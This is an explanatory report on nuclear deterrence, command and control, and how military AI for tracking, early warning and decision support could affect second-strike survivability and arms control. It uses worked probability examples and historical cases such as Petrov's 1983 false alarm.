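# Nuclear guarantees and arms control when armed forces adopt AI

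## What nuclear deterrence and arms control assume

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation. In arms control, rival states use treaties or looser pledges to limit the weapons they build and deploy. The United States and the Soviet Union largely developed both during the Cold War. Nine states now hold nuclear weapons. Deterrence works only if some weapons survive a first strike, warnings of attack are accurate, orders reach the people who fire the weapons, and political leaders decide whether to use them. Arms control works only if states can believe or check their rivals' promises. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks that bear on all these conditions.

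### Survival, allies and stability

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. An arsenal that an enemy could destroy in one strike would deter very little, and in a crisis it might invite that strike. The United States seeks second-strike capability through a triad of long-range missiles on land, missiles on submarines, and bombers, which Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Missile silos are fixed, while submarines hide at sea and bombers can leave their bases.

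The threat to all three is counterforce, which means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that direct them. The chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* in the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters lists the typical targets: bomber and submarine bases, silos, air defences, command centres and weapon stores. Such targets may be mobile, buried or defended, so counterforce requires many accurate weapons and good information about where to send them.

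A nuclear state may also promise to deter attacks on an ally, if necessary by using nuclear weapons, which is called extended deterrence. Both the adversary and the ally have to believe the promise, and convincing the ally is called assurance. US policy has aimed to cover over 30 allies and partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026), though this year's National Defense Strategy does not explicitly mention extended deterrence. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that analysts have often objected to a policy that depends on appearing willing to risk suicide for another country, sacrificing New York to defend London or Seoul.

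Strategic stability exists when no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons. It tends to result when both sides have secure second-strike forces, since neither then gains from a first strike and a few extra missiles change little. If one side's forces become easy to find, that side has reason to fire its weapons before it loses them, and its opponent has reason to strike while it still can.

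### From the sensor to the launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that detect an attack and carry a leader's orders to the weapons. The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) estimates that it includes about 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

If a missile is launched towards the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes, and ground radars track it later in its flight. The Department of Defense divides the process into four steps. In surveillance, the sensors and their crews detect and report the event. In correlation, analysts combine those reports with intelligence. In warning, operators look at automated displays and confirm by voice with the sensor sites that the data are valid. In assessment, a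 senior officer judges how likely it is that an attack is under way. For North America, this is the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. The procedure calls for two independent sources that work by different physics, such as infrared and radar, because a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other.

The assessment then goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff over an emergency conference, where military leaders explain the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president may seek advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The president picks a prepared plan or, if time allows, asks for a new one from Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces. The president proves his identity with codes he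 reportedly carries on a card, and the order goes out.

The order reaches the forces as an emergency action message. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a STRATCOM instruction that Hayes's institute obtained under freedom of information law. It reports that the official timeline from message to weapon release covers receipt, decoding, validation, authentication and the operation of permissive action links, which are coded locks on the weapons. If the fixed command centres are destroyed, airborne ones take over. One E-4B command aircraft stays ready to take off within minutes, and the E-6B can relay orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews or launch the land-based missiles itself. The command system must also keep working after the first salvo. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) lists lasting control of the surviving forces among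 the system's basic functions.

A missile launched from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose, after allowing time to detect the attack and transmit the warning. The time pressure is greatest for a president who wants to fire before the incoming warheads land, an option called launch under attack, while one who trusts U.S. submarines to survive can wait.

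Some other states also keep nuclear weapons under political control, though their arrangements differ. In Britain, according to Gower (2020), who worked on the British system, the prime minister or nominated ministers have always had the first authority to release nuclear weapons, and a senior air force commander was the last resort in the years before submarines took over the nuclear role.

The whole nuclear system must always let the forces carry out a valid order, in any conditions, and must never let a weapon go off by accident or without authority. Cortino and Murphy call this the "always/never" requirement. Specialists also distinguish positive controls, which keep weapons available, from negative controls, which prevent their use by mistake. Measures that help meet one demand can make the other harder to meet. A coded lock stops a rogue crew but adds a step that can fail under attack.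 Giving more officers the authority to fire makes retaliation more certain but also makes unauthorized launch more likely. An AI system that speeds up a warning or an order therefore has to meet both demands, and meeting the first is no evidence that it meets the second.

### A simple chain of retaliation

Much of the argument about AI and nuclear weapons concerns how likely retaliation is, and a small model helps to keep the pieces apart. It is a simplification. Let *p* be the probability that an attack brings nuclear retaliation:

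*p* = P(forces survive) × P(the order gets through, given survival) × P(leaders choose to retaliate, given both)

"Forces survive" means that enough of them survive to do the damage that deters. "The order gets through" means that the whole command system works, so that an order would arrive if a leader gave one. Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, so the three can be multiplied even if they are not independent.

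Now take an attacker who gains *V* if no retaliation comes and loses *C* if it does. The expected return from attacking is (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*. If staying at peace counts as zero, the attacker holds back when that sum is negative, which is to say when

*p* > *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If the nuclear state itself is attacked, its forces might survive with probability 0.95, the order to retaliate might get through with probability 0.95, and its leaders might choose to retaliate with probability 0.90. These figures are invented but plausible, and together they make the probability of retaliation about 0.81. If retaliation would hurt the attacker nineteen times as much as an unanswered attack would benefit it (*V* = 1, *C* = 19), the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The probability of retaliation is about sixteen times that.

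That is a wide margin. Even if better tracking halved the chance of survival, *p* would be about 0.41, still far above 0.05. With the other two links unchanged, survival would have to fall below 6 per cent before the attack became worthwhile. But a counterforce strike lowers *C* as well as *p*, because a handful of surviving warheads does less harm than hundreds. If *C* fell to 1, the threshold would rise to 0.50, and a *p* of 0.41 would no longer deter. Extended deterrence can weaken the third link. A president who would almost certainly retaliate for the destruction of an American city may hesitate to do so for an ally's city, because retaliating could bring missiles down on the United States.

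The US Department of Defense calculates the probability that a weapon arrives by multiplying the weapon system's reliability by its chance of surviving an enemy strike before launch and its chance of penetrating defences. The chance of surviving corresponds roughly to "forces survive". STRATCOM measures "the order gets through" separately, as the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit the weapon. The measured values are secret, but Hayes found one set of grades in the instruction. For the radio link from the airborne launch aircraft to the silos, connectivity of 99 per cent over a year is graded green and anything below 96 per cent red. These results come from peacetime exercises, and nobody can test the link under nuclear attack. Hayes's main complaint is that the Department leaves this measure out of the arrival calculation and assumes that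 a proper order has been given. He fears that the result may give commanders and presidents false confidence. These calculations also leave out the third link, the leader's choice.

### What the chain leaves out

There is little evidence that leaders choose between war and peace by comparing expected values, and the formula omits several factors that matter to the rest of the subject.

One is perception, because an attacker acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be too high or too low. A rival may believe that it has found every submarine when the force is still safe. The defender's beliefs also matter, because a government that doubts its own forces may keep them ready to launch more quickly.

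Assigning a value of zero to staying at peace is also questionable. In a crisis, a leader may expect to be struck tomorrow if he does not strike today. If *W* is the value of waiting, the condition for deterrence becomes *p* > (*V* − *W*) / (*V* + *C*). With the same figures as before and *W* at −16, the threshold is 0.85, and the healthy *p* of 0.81 no longer deters. The attacker strikes because waiting looks nearly as bad as retaliation, a danger that strategic stability is meant to exclude. Ellsberg (1960) worked on an early, related comparison of striking and waiting at the RAND Corporation, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*.

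The formula also leaves out war started by mistake. It accounts for failing to retaliate but not for "retaliating" against an attack that never happened, although the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. It therefore covers only the "always" half of the always/never requirement. A change that raised all three probabilities could still make the world more dangerous if it also raised the chance of a launch in error.

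Finally, some threats work by risk alone. The economist Thomas Schelling described how a state that could not credibly threaten to start a nuclear war might still coerce an opponent through "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war" (quoted in History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*). The opponent takes that risk seriously because the state does not fully control it. Such a threat does not require a leader who would calmly choose to retaliate, so the third link in the chain does not cover it.

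### Where AI enters

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, trace automation in NC3 back decades, to early-warning software that recognizes a missile launch by fixed rules and passes the result to a person for validation. Newer systems learn patterns from data. At NORAD, Pathfinder combines the output of more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Shanahan (2025), a retired US general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. He and the other two analysts seem to disagree mostly about what counts as AI and which systems belong to NC3. Shanahan thought AI was almost certain to enter the neighbouring systems that feed the nuclear ones, and he worried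 that leaders might not know it was there.

Five military uses of AI affect nuclear deterrence and arms control. Sensing and tracking software searches images, sound and radar returns for submarines and mobile missiles, which affects whether those forces would survive an attack. It can help a state hide its own forces as well as find an opponent's. Early-warning software helps determine whether an apparent attack is real. Decision-support software sorts information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a person who decides, which affects what leaders choose and how long they have to choose. AI-assisted cyber operations can corrupt sensor data or block orders, and can also help defend against both. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human input, and they might be used to search for and attack nuclear forces or to carry nuclear warheads.

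Human control over these systems varies by degree. A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot act until a person authorizes the action. A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out* of the loop when the system acts and nobody can step in. For example, a gun that defends a ship against missiles may wait for the gunner to press a button, fire by itself unless the gunner switches it off, or fire with no gunner at all. Being on the loop can be nominal, as when a supervisor has only two seconds to object.

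The terms also don't specify which tasks require a human in the loop. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision on nuclear use, but "informing" could cover a great deal or very little. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Herbert Lin of Stanford University complains that such public commitments often leave unclear whether they cover the assessment of early-warning data. A president might keep full authority over the launch but base the decision on an assessment that no person had checked.

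### What arms control needs besides

Arms control depends on the same surviving forces and working command systems, because a state that doubts them will not accept limits. Its best-known products are treaties such as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which governs which states may lawfully have nuclear weapons, and New START, which capped US and Russian strategic forces until it expired without a successor in February 2026 (Perry World House, 2026). States also use confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of tests, that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons.

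A treaty depends on promises that the other side can check. Inspectors and satellites can count silos and submarines, but they cannot show how a command system works inside. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia Pacific* gives this as the reason that strategic arms control agreements do not include NC3. Software raises the same problem, because inspecting the outside of a missile or command post does not reveal what code runs inside.

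The limits must also leave each side safe from a first strike. Lower limits reduce the number of silos an attacker can aim at, but they also leave the other side fewer warheads to retaliate with. If a tenth of a state's warheads would survive an attack, a state with 1,000 keeps 100. Under a ceiling of 100, it keeps ten. If its rival's sensors improve until only one warhead in fifty survives, it keeps two. A government that expects such an improvement during the life of a treaty has a reason to refuse a low ceiling, even if it fully trusts the inspectors.

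## Whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

Better sensors could reduce the share of a state's nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, and some analysts expect this largely because of AI. How far that share could fall depends on how each kind of weapon is protected, since a method that finds missile trucks may be useless against submarines.

### How the weapons survive

Rivals know where missile silos are, so silos rely on reinforced concrete to protect the missiles from anything but a direct hit or a very near miss. Submarines and mobile launchers are easy to destroy once found, so they depend on concealment. States add redundancy by keeping large and varied forces, so that an attacker has to solve several problems at once.

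Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The search area runs to tens of millions of square miles. Seawater blocks nearly all radar, so searchers must rely mostly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean distorts that sound and adds background noise, which commercial shipping is making louder. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has heard the other.

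Russia and China also put long-range missiles on large trucks. Once the trucks are out on the roads, crews can hide them under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. But Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that both countries keep their launchers in garrison in peacetime, where they are as easy to target as silos. Bombers on their airfields and submarines in port are just as exposed. In a surprise attack, the only weapons whose locations the attacker didn't know might be those on a handful of submarines at sea.

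### What AI adds to the search

No single sensor follows a submarine for long. Sonar may pick up a faint sound, a magnetic detector a slight disturbance from the steel hull, and a radar satellite a trace of a wake on the surface. Software can combine readings that would mean little separately. Suppose three sensors each give a reading that is five times as likely when a submarine is present as when absent. If their errors are independent, the three together multiply the odds by 125. A patch of sea that had one chance in 10,000 of holding a submarine now has about one in 80. Those odds are too low to justify firing a weapon, but they are good enough to send a drone or an aircraft for a closer look.

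Finding hidden forces therefore also depends on steering the sensors. Software can choose where to search next and redirect a satellite or drone while a detection is still recent. The US Office of Naval Research ran a programme, Task Force Ocean, that according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sought to build ocean datasets and train software to track better than people can. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect a submarine heading for the open sea.

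A shortage of analysts often limits the search for hidden nuclear forces on land. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its staff can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so it is easy to get photographs for training software to recognize them.

Some civilian and contractor results show how much software could help with the search. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020) reports an earlier test over about 90,000 square kilometres of China's south-eastern coast. Software cut the area people had to examine by a factor of 660, to about 135 square kilometres. Analysts then checked some 2,100 candidate sites in about 42 minutes, 81 times faster than an ordinary visual search. However, air-defence sites have a recognisable layout and stay in place much longer than a missile truck on patrol. In *Deep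 Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery*, Pritt (2020) describes software built at Lockheed Martin that detected and classified aircraft, cars and ships with over 95 per cent accuracy on a public set of satellite images, though he also notes that such targets are difficult to detect.

Software that scores 95 per cent in tests can still produce mostly false alarms when real targets are rare. Suppose that it recognises 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other large vehicles. In a region with 200 launchers and 100,000 trucks, it would flag 190 launchers and 5,000 trucks, so fewer than four alarms in a hundred would be real. Radio intercepts or a second look could rule out many false alarms, but that takes time, and the launchers may move. Both studies are also six years old, and governments keep their results against real nuclear forces secret, so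 the public figures are a poor guide to what the best military systems can do today.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker has to succeed at three things in a row:

P(launcher destroyed) = P(found) × P(still there when the weapon arrives) × P(destroyed)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If all three are 0.95, the overall probability of destroying a launcher is about 0.86, and on average about 29 of 200 launchers survive. An overall probability of 0.90 requires about 0.965 at each step.

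AI raises the chance of finding a mobile launcher. By shortening the delay between the sighting and the order to fire, it can also raise the chance that the launcher is still there when the weapon arrives. The launcher can still move during the weapon's flight, however. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, which is a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle covers about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce both areas, but doubling the time or the truck's speed still quadruples the area. Most unclassified models assume that the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller circle requires far fewer of them. Pranay Vaddi, who was senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States might need two or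 three warheads for a launcher in a forest if it missed or was unsure of a hit. A conventional weapon already circling nearby could destroy the launcher without any nuclear warheads.

If an attacker destroys each of 200 mobile launchers with probability 0.90, independently of the rest, an average of 20 survive. The chance that none survives is 0.90²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. The table shows this result along with those for higher probabilities of destruction and for a smaller force.

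| Force | Chance of destroying each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 launchers | 0.90 | 20 | under one in a billion |
| 200 launchers | 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
| 200 launchers | 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 5 submarines | 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |

Some weapons in a large force are likely to survive even if the attacker has a high chance of destroying each one. With only five submarines, however, a 0.90 chance of sinking each one gives the attacker a better than even chance of sinking them all. The submarines' safety depends on their being much harder to find than trucks. Each surviving submarine also matters more than a surviving truck, because it can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's estimate.

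The weak assumption is that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. The launchers share a design, a road network and operating habits, and the attacker uses the same software to search for all of them. Suppose a new tracking method has a 0.90 probability of exposing the whole force and otherwise fails completely. Each launcher still faces a 0.90 chance of destruction, and 20 still survive on average, but there is now a 90 per cent chance that none survives and a 10 per cent chance that all 200 do.

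A much smaller chance of a breakthrough also matters. Suppose the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding a method that destroys each launcher with probability 0.999, and that without it the probability is 0.889. The average is again 0.90, but the chance of destroying every launcher is about 8 per cent, over a hundred million times higher than if each launcher's fate were independent. Launchers can also be lost together without any new science. If twenty are in one garrison, a single strike can destroy them all.

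Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. A decoy that fools the tracking software in one valley will probably fool it in every other valley. The average number of surviving launchers is therefore a poor summary of the risk for both governments, and neither can tell from a count of launchers how likely they are to survive or be destroyed together.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, made the best-known argument that nuclear forces are losing their protection. They attribute this mainly to better accuracy and better sensors, and count AI among several advances in computing that improve both. According to their summary in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017.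 The improvement came from better submarine navigation and missile guidance. At the 1985 rate, an attacker would have needed about 25 warheads per silo to reach 90 per cent, even if the explosions did not interfere with one another. At the 2017 rate, an attacker who fired one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 standing, and firing two at each would leave about two, provided that the misses are independent.

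Lieber and Press's evidence on concealment is less exact. In the 1991 Gulf War the coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. They also report that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that machine learning trained on years of surveillance data could speed up the search for launchers, and that some analysts expect networks of drones above, on and under the water to threaten submarines. Lieber and Press still call the search for mobile forces a major challenge. They think powerful states can keep their arsenals safe, but weaker states with small arsenals will struggle to do so.

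Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that most of what a disarming strike requires has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. The attacker has to stop the victim from launching on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever is left, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten, and that a country with a large lead in AI would get those savings while its rival did not. That country could then afford large constellations of radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones and thousands of interceptors. He thinks only the United States and China could attempt this, and estimates that it would take two to five years once one of them had a sufficient lead.

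Much depends on whether costs would fall tenfold. Pimpale supports that figure with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spent 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and he thinks AI could automate most of both. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on production, including materials, components and technicians. Even if AI eliminated all research, development and administration costs, total cost would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale replies that components would also become cheaper, since much of their price is engineering and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Such savings are plausible for some components, but much less obvious for rocket fuel, launch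 sites and the factory space needed to build satellites by the thousand.

His argument is a version of the broader claim that whoever builds the most advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would bring such an advantage. One of the plainer reasons for doubt is that even a much richer and more advanced state would still have to fear a rival's nuclear arsenal if that arsenal can survive an attack.

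### Oceans, decoys and an attacker's doubts

Some of the objections concern the physical limits of sensors and drones. Radar satellites can detect a moving submarine's wake only in certain conditions. According to Pimpale, laser satellites might find a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. He concedes that only underwater drones could follow submarines continuously. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such drones have little endurance and limited ability to report secretly, and that covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. Russian and Chinese submarines tend to stay near home, where their own navies can destroy or jam the drones. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable retaliatory force for the next 20 years and beyond.

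Former officials disagree about this. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that transparent oceans were not close, though he thought that even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, was "profoundly worried". He found it hard to believe that a ship hundreds of feet long could stay hidden from the sensors now coming, and said that planners could not count on it even for the next five to ten years. He would still build the new Columbia-class submarines. Stefanick's forecast is better supported for now because it works through particular measures and countermeasures, while McGuire argues from the general direction of detection technology. Still, twenty years is a long time to predict anything that depends on AI.

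The side being hunted can also protect its forces. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald criticizes other scholars for assuming that mobile missiles will be operated badly. In his model, simple changes in how crews operate keep the launchers safe today, and technical countermeasures, some already in service, could protect them into the near future. Cheap measures include netting over roads and dummy launchers. If an attacker cannot tell 200 launchers from 800 decoys, 500 accurate warheads would destroy about 100 of the launchers. At sea, a loudspeaker playing recorded submarine noise can draw searchers away from the real submarine.

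AI can also improve deception. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whose work Lalwani described to 80,000 Hours, argues that states could use it to design tricks that offset a rival's better surveillance. A defender could test thousands of decoy shapes or movement patterns against its own recognition software and deploy the ones that fooled it. Some would still fail, because the defender would not know exactly which software the attacker used. In related work on hidden weapons programmes, Allison and Herzog (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that combining thermal satellite images with AI has shown early promise in detecting nuclear facilities, but that deliberate masking still makes detection without human help difficult.

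Countermeasures help a state only if it adopts them in time. In a paper on Cold War anti-submarine warfare, Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the Soviet Union was slow to quieten its submarines and change how it used them between the 1960s and the 1980s, which gave the US Navy a real but temporary advantage. According to Winter-Levy, that advantage never enabled the United States to disarm the Soviet Union.

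Training data are another difficulty. An attacker may have many recordings of a rival's submarines on routine patrol but hardly any of how they behave when a war is about to start. Crews may save special routes and tactics for that moment, so software that performs well in peacetime could fail then.

The attacker must also locate every target at the same time. If it can locate each of five submarines 90 per cent of the time, independently, it knows where all five are 59 per cent of the time, so an attacker in no hurry can wait for such a moment. With 200 dispersed launchers at the same rate, that moment would practically never come. The need to locate every target at once therefore protects large mixed forces far better than small ones, unless one breakthrough exposes everything together.

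Finally, a leader has to believe the calculation. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials reported that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Nobody could test that claim without starting a war. In the deterrence model with the earlier figures, the attacker would lose nineteen times as much from retaliation as it would gain from an unanswered attack, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance that the enemy's forces survive is below 6 per cent. A leader would have to be about 94 per cent sure that the strike would disarm the enemy, after allowing for doubts about both the software and its results. A leader who sees even a one in ten chance that decoys have fooled the system should therefore not attack. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online forum essay, similarly argues that a large technological lead might make a disarming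 strike possible, but not certain enough to act on.

The threshold would be lower for a leader who thought an enemy's surviving weapons could do only tolerable harm. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to be a strong deterrent, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Many academics hold something like this view. US policy, however, has long favoured damage limitation, which treats the loss of two cities as very different from the loss of twenty. Under that policy, destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons would be a considerable achievement, and the aim would then be to deal with the rest.

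### Missile defence and the missiles that are left

Missile defence could stop missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale. If an enemy fired 200 missiles with one warhead each, and the United States fired one interceptor at each of 44 warheads, it would stop about 24 and 176 would get through. If a US first strike had already destroyed 90 per cent of the missiles, only 20 would remain. The United States could then fire two interceptors at each, which would raise the chance of a hit to about 80 per cent, and about four would get through. A rival therefore has to consider even a modest defence together with a possible first strike.

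The calculation no longer holds if the attacker uses decoys. If each of the 20 warheads travels with ten convincing decoys, the defence faces 220 objects and can shoot at only a fifth of them, so about 18 warheads get through. Software might learn to distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need data on decoys that rivals have good reason to hide. Rivals could also conduct misleading flight tests to corrupt what the software learns.

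Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system, is meant to go much further. Pimpale says the United States is using it to pursue interceptors in orbit, an idea it dropped after the 1980s because of cost. In his example, if a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defender cannot keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the missile stayed at $1 million, building more interceptors would make sense. He thinks such savings could make a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors affordable. Winter-Levy gives a current estimate of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not an arsenal as large as Russia's.

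Rivals would also have years to respond while the interceptors were being launched. They could build more missiles and decoys, attack the satellites, or deliver warheads by other routes, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing. A shield is therefore dangerous mostly when combined with a first strike, because it would then have to stop only the weapons that survived. A defence that would fail against a full attack may still alarm a country with a small arsenal.

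### Fear before the capability exists

Governments could react before any of this works. Pimpale expects states that fear for their arsenals to build more weapons, shorten decision times, rely more on launch on warning and threaten one another's satellites. They might also sabotage a rival's AI training or cut off its supply of chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks of an AI race, because a state that believes its rival is about to gain total superiority has a reason to attack first.

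The crisis threshold for deterrence, (*V* − *W*) / (*V* + *C*), shows why, because such fears lower *W*, the value of waiting. With the earlier figures and *W* at zero, the threshold is 0.05. A government that expects to lose its means of retaliation within a few years might put *W* at −5, which raises the threshold to 0.30. Today's weapons are the same in both cases, but the expectation makes peace less attractive. An expectation based on exaggerated claims about AI would have the same effect.

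People are quite likely to exaggerate how well AI can find hidden nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early periods of hype in which people believe a technology works better than it does. It also argues that states with little confidence in their second-strike capability are the most likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their own nuclear systems. A false belief that AI can find submarines could therefore do harm by leading states to take those risks.

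Secrecy makes such beliefs hard to correct. A rival can photograph new satellites and count interceptors, and it has time to respond. But it may not know about a program that extracts more from data the other side already collects, as Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours. The fastest gains in tracking could therefore be invisible, and a cautious government may prepare for gains that never happened. Adding decoys is fairly harmless, but some other preparations protect the force while making accidents more likely. Trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a local commander who may fire on his own authority can do so by mistake.

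## Early warning and reliable communications

A government that fears losing its arsenal has a reason to launch sooner, which makes it more dependent on accurate warnings. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. The links that carry orders can also lose a genuine order or accept a false one. AI could reduce some of these errors and cause others.

### False alarms that began after the sensors

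Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, traces automation in US warning systems to SAGE, a 1950s air-defence network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors. (Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not the Hayes who analysed the STRATCOM instruction.) Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain later filtered cluttered echoes automatically, and from the 1970s satellites used software to pick out the heat of missile engines from the background.

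The American requirement for two kinds of sensor protects against a fault in either one, but not against errors introduced later in the warning system. In November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a simulated Soviet attack from a training tape as if it were real. In June 1980 a failed computer chip caused more false warnings. Both incidents put US nuclear forces on higher alert, although the satellites and radars had not detected an attack. In 1979 officers held a threat assessment conference, an emergency call to judge the data, but did not go on to a missile attack conference, where they would have begun to coordinate a response. Better sensors would not have prevented either alarm. Comparing their displays with reports from the sensor sites helped officers judge the warnings.

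### Petrov's alarm

In the best-known Soviet false alarm, on 26 September 1983, a warning centre near Moscow received satellite reports that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. According to the usual account, which draws heavily on his later interviews, he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the recently introduced system, and ground radars showed nothing. The system had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for engine heat.

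In a *Foreign Affairs* essay covered by Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света*, Erin Dumbacher argues that only Petrov's judgement averted a possible Soviet counterattack. This may overstate his role, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and leaders who received a confirmed warning that month would have been inclined to believe it.

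Petrov's reasoning is a useful test for AI because much of it did not come from the satellite data. Software trained only to recognise engine heat would have had no information about how many missiles an attacker would fire. Its designers could add a rule that treats warnings of small attacks as suspect, but that rule would fail if an enemy really did fire five missiles. Hays notes that Russia's nuclear threats may show a growing interest in limited nuclear use, so an officer today would have less reason than Petrov to dismiss a warning of a small attack.

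### How likely an alarm is to be real

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system could give mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. An alarm here means a warning that has passed the technical checks and reached a leader.

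Over a million days, the system would face about one real attack and give 100 false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is therefore only about 1 per cent. In general, if *a* is the daily chance of attack, *d* the chance of detecting one and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack,

P(attack | alarm) = *ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

The table shows how the answer changes with better sensors and in a crisis.

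| Situation | Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 days | 1% |
| Ordinary day, better system | 1 in a million | 1 in a million days | 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 days | 99% |
| Crisis that also causes false alarms | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 days | 50% |

Even if a state cut false alarms a hundredfold, an alarm on an ordinary day would still have no better than an even chance of being real. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change any figure in the last column. It would help a state avoid missing an attack, but it would give leaders hardly any more reason to believe an alarm.

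In a crisis, the original system seems almost infallible only because leaders think an attack is likely, and they may be wrong. If they put the daily chance of an attack at one in 100 when it is really one in 10,000, they will be 99 per cent sure that an alarm is real when the chance is only 50 per cent. Dumbacher warns, according to Dnes.bg, that a deepfake, a convincing forged video or recording, could persuade a leader that an enemy is about to strike. The leader could then mistake a sensor fault for confirmation.

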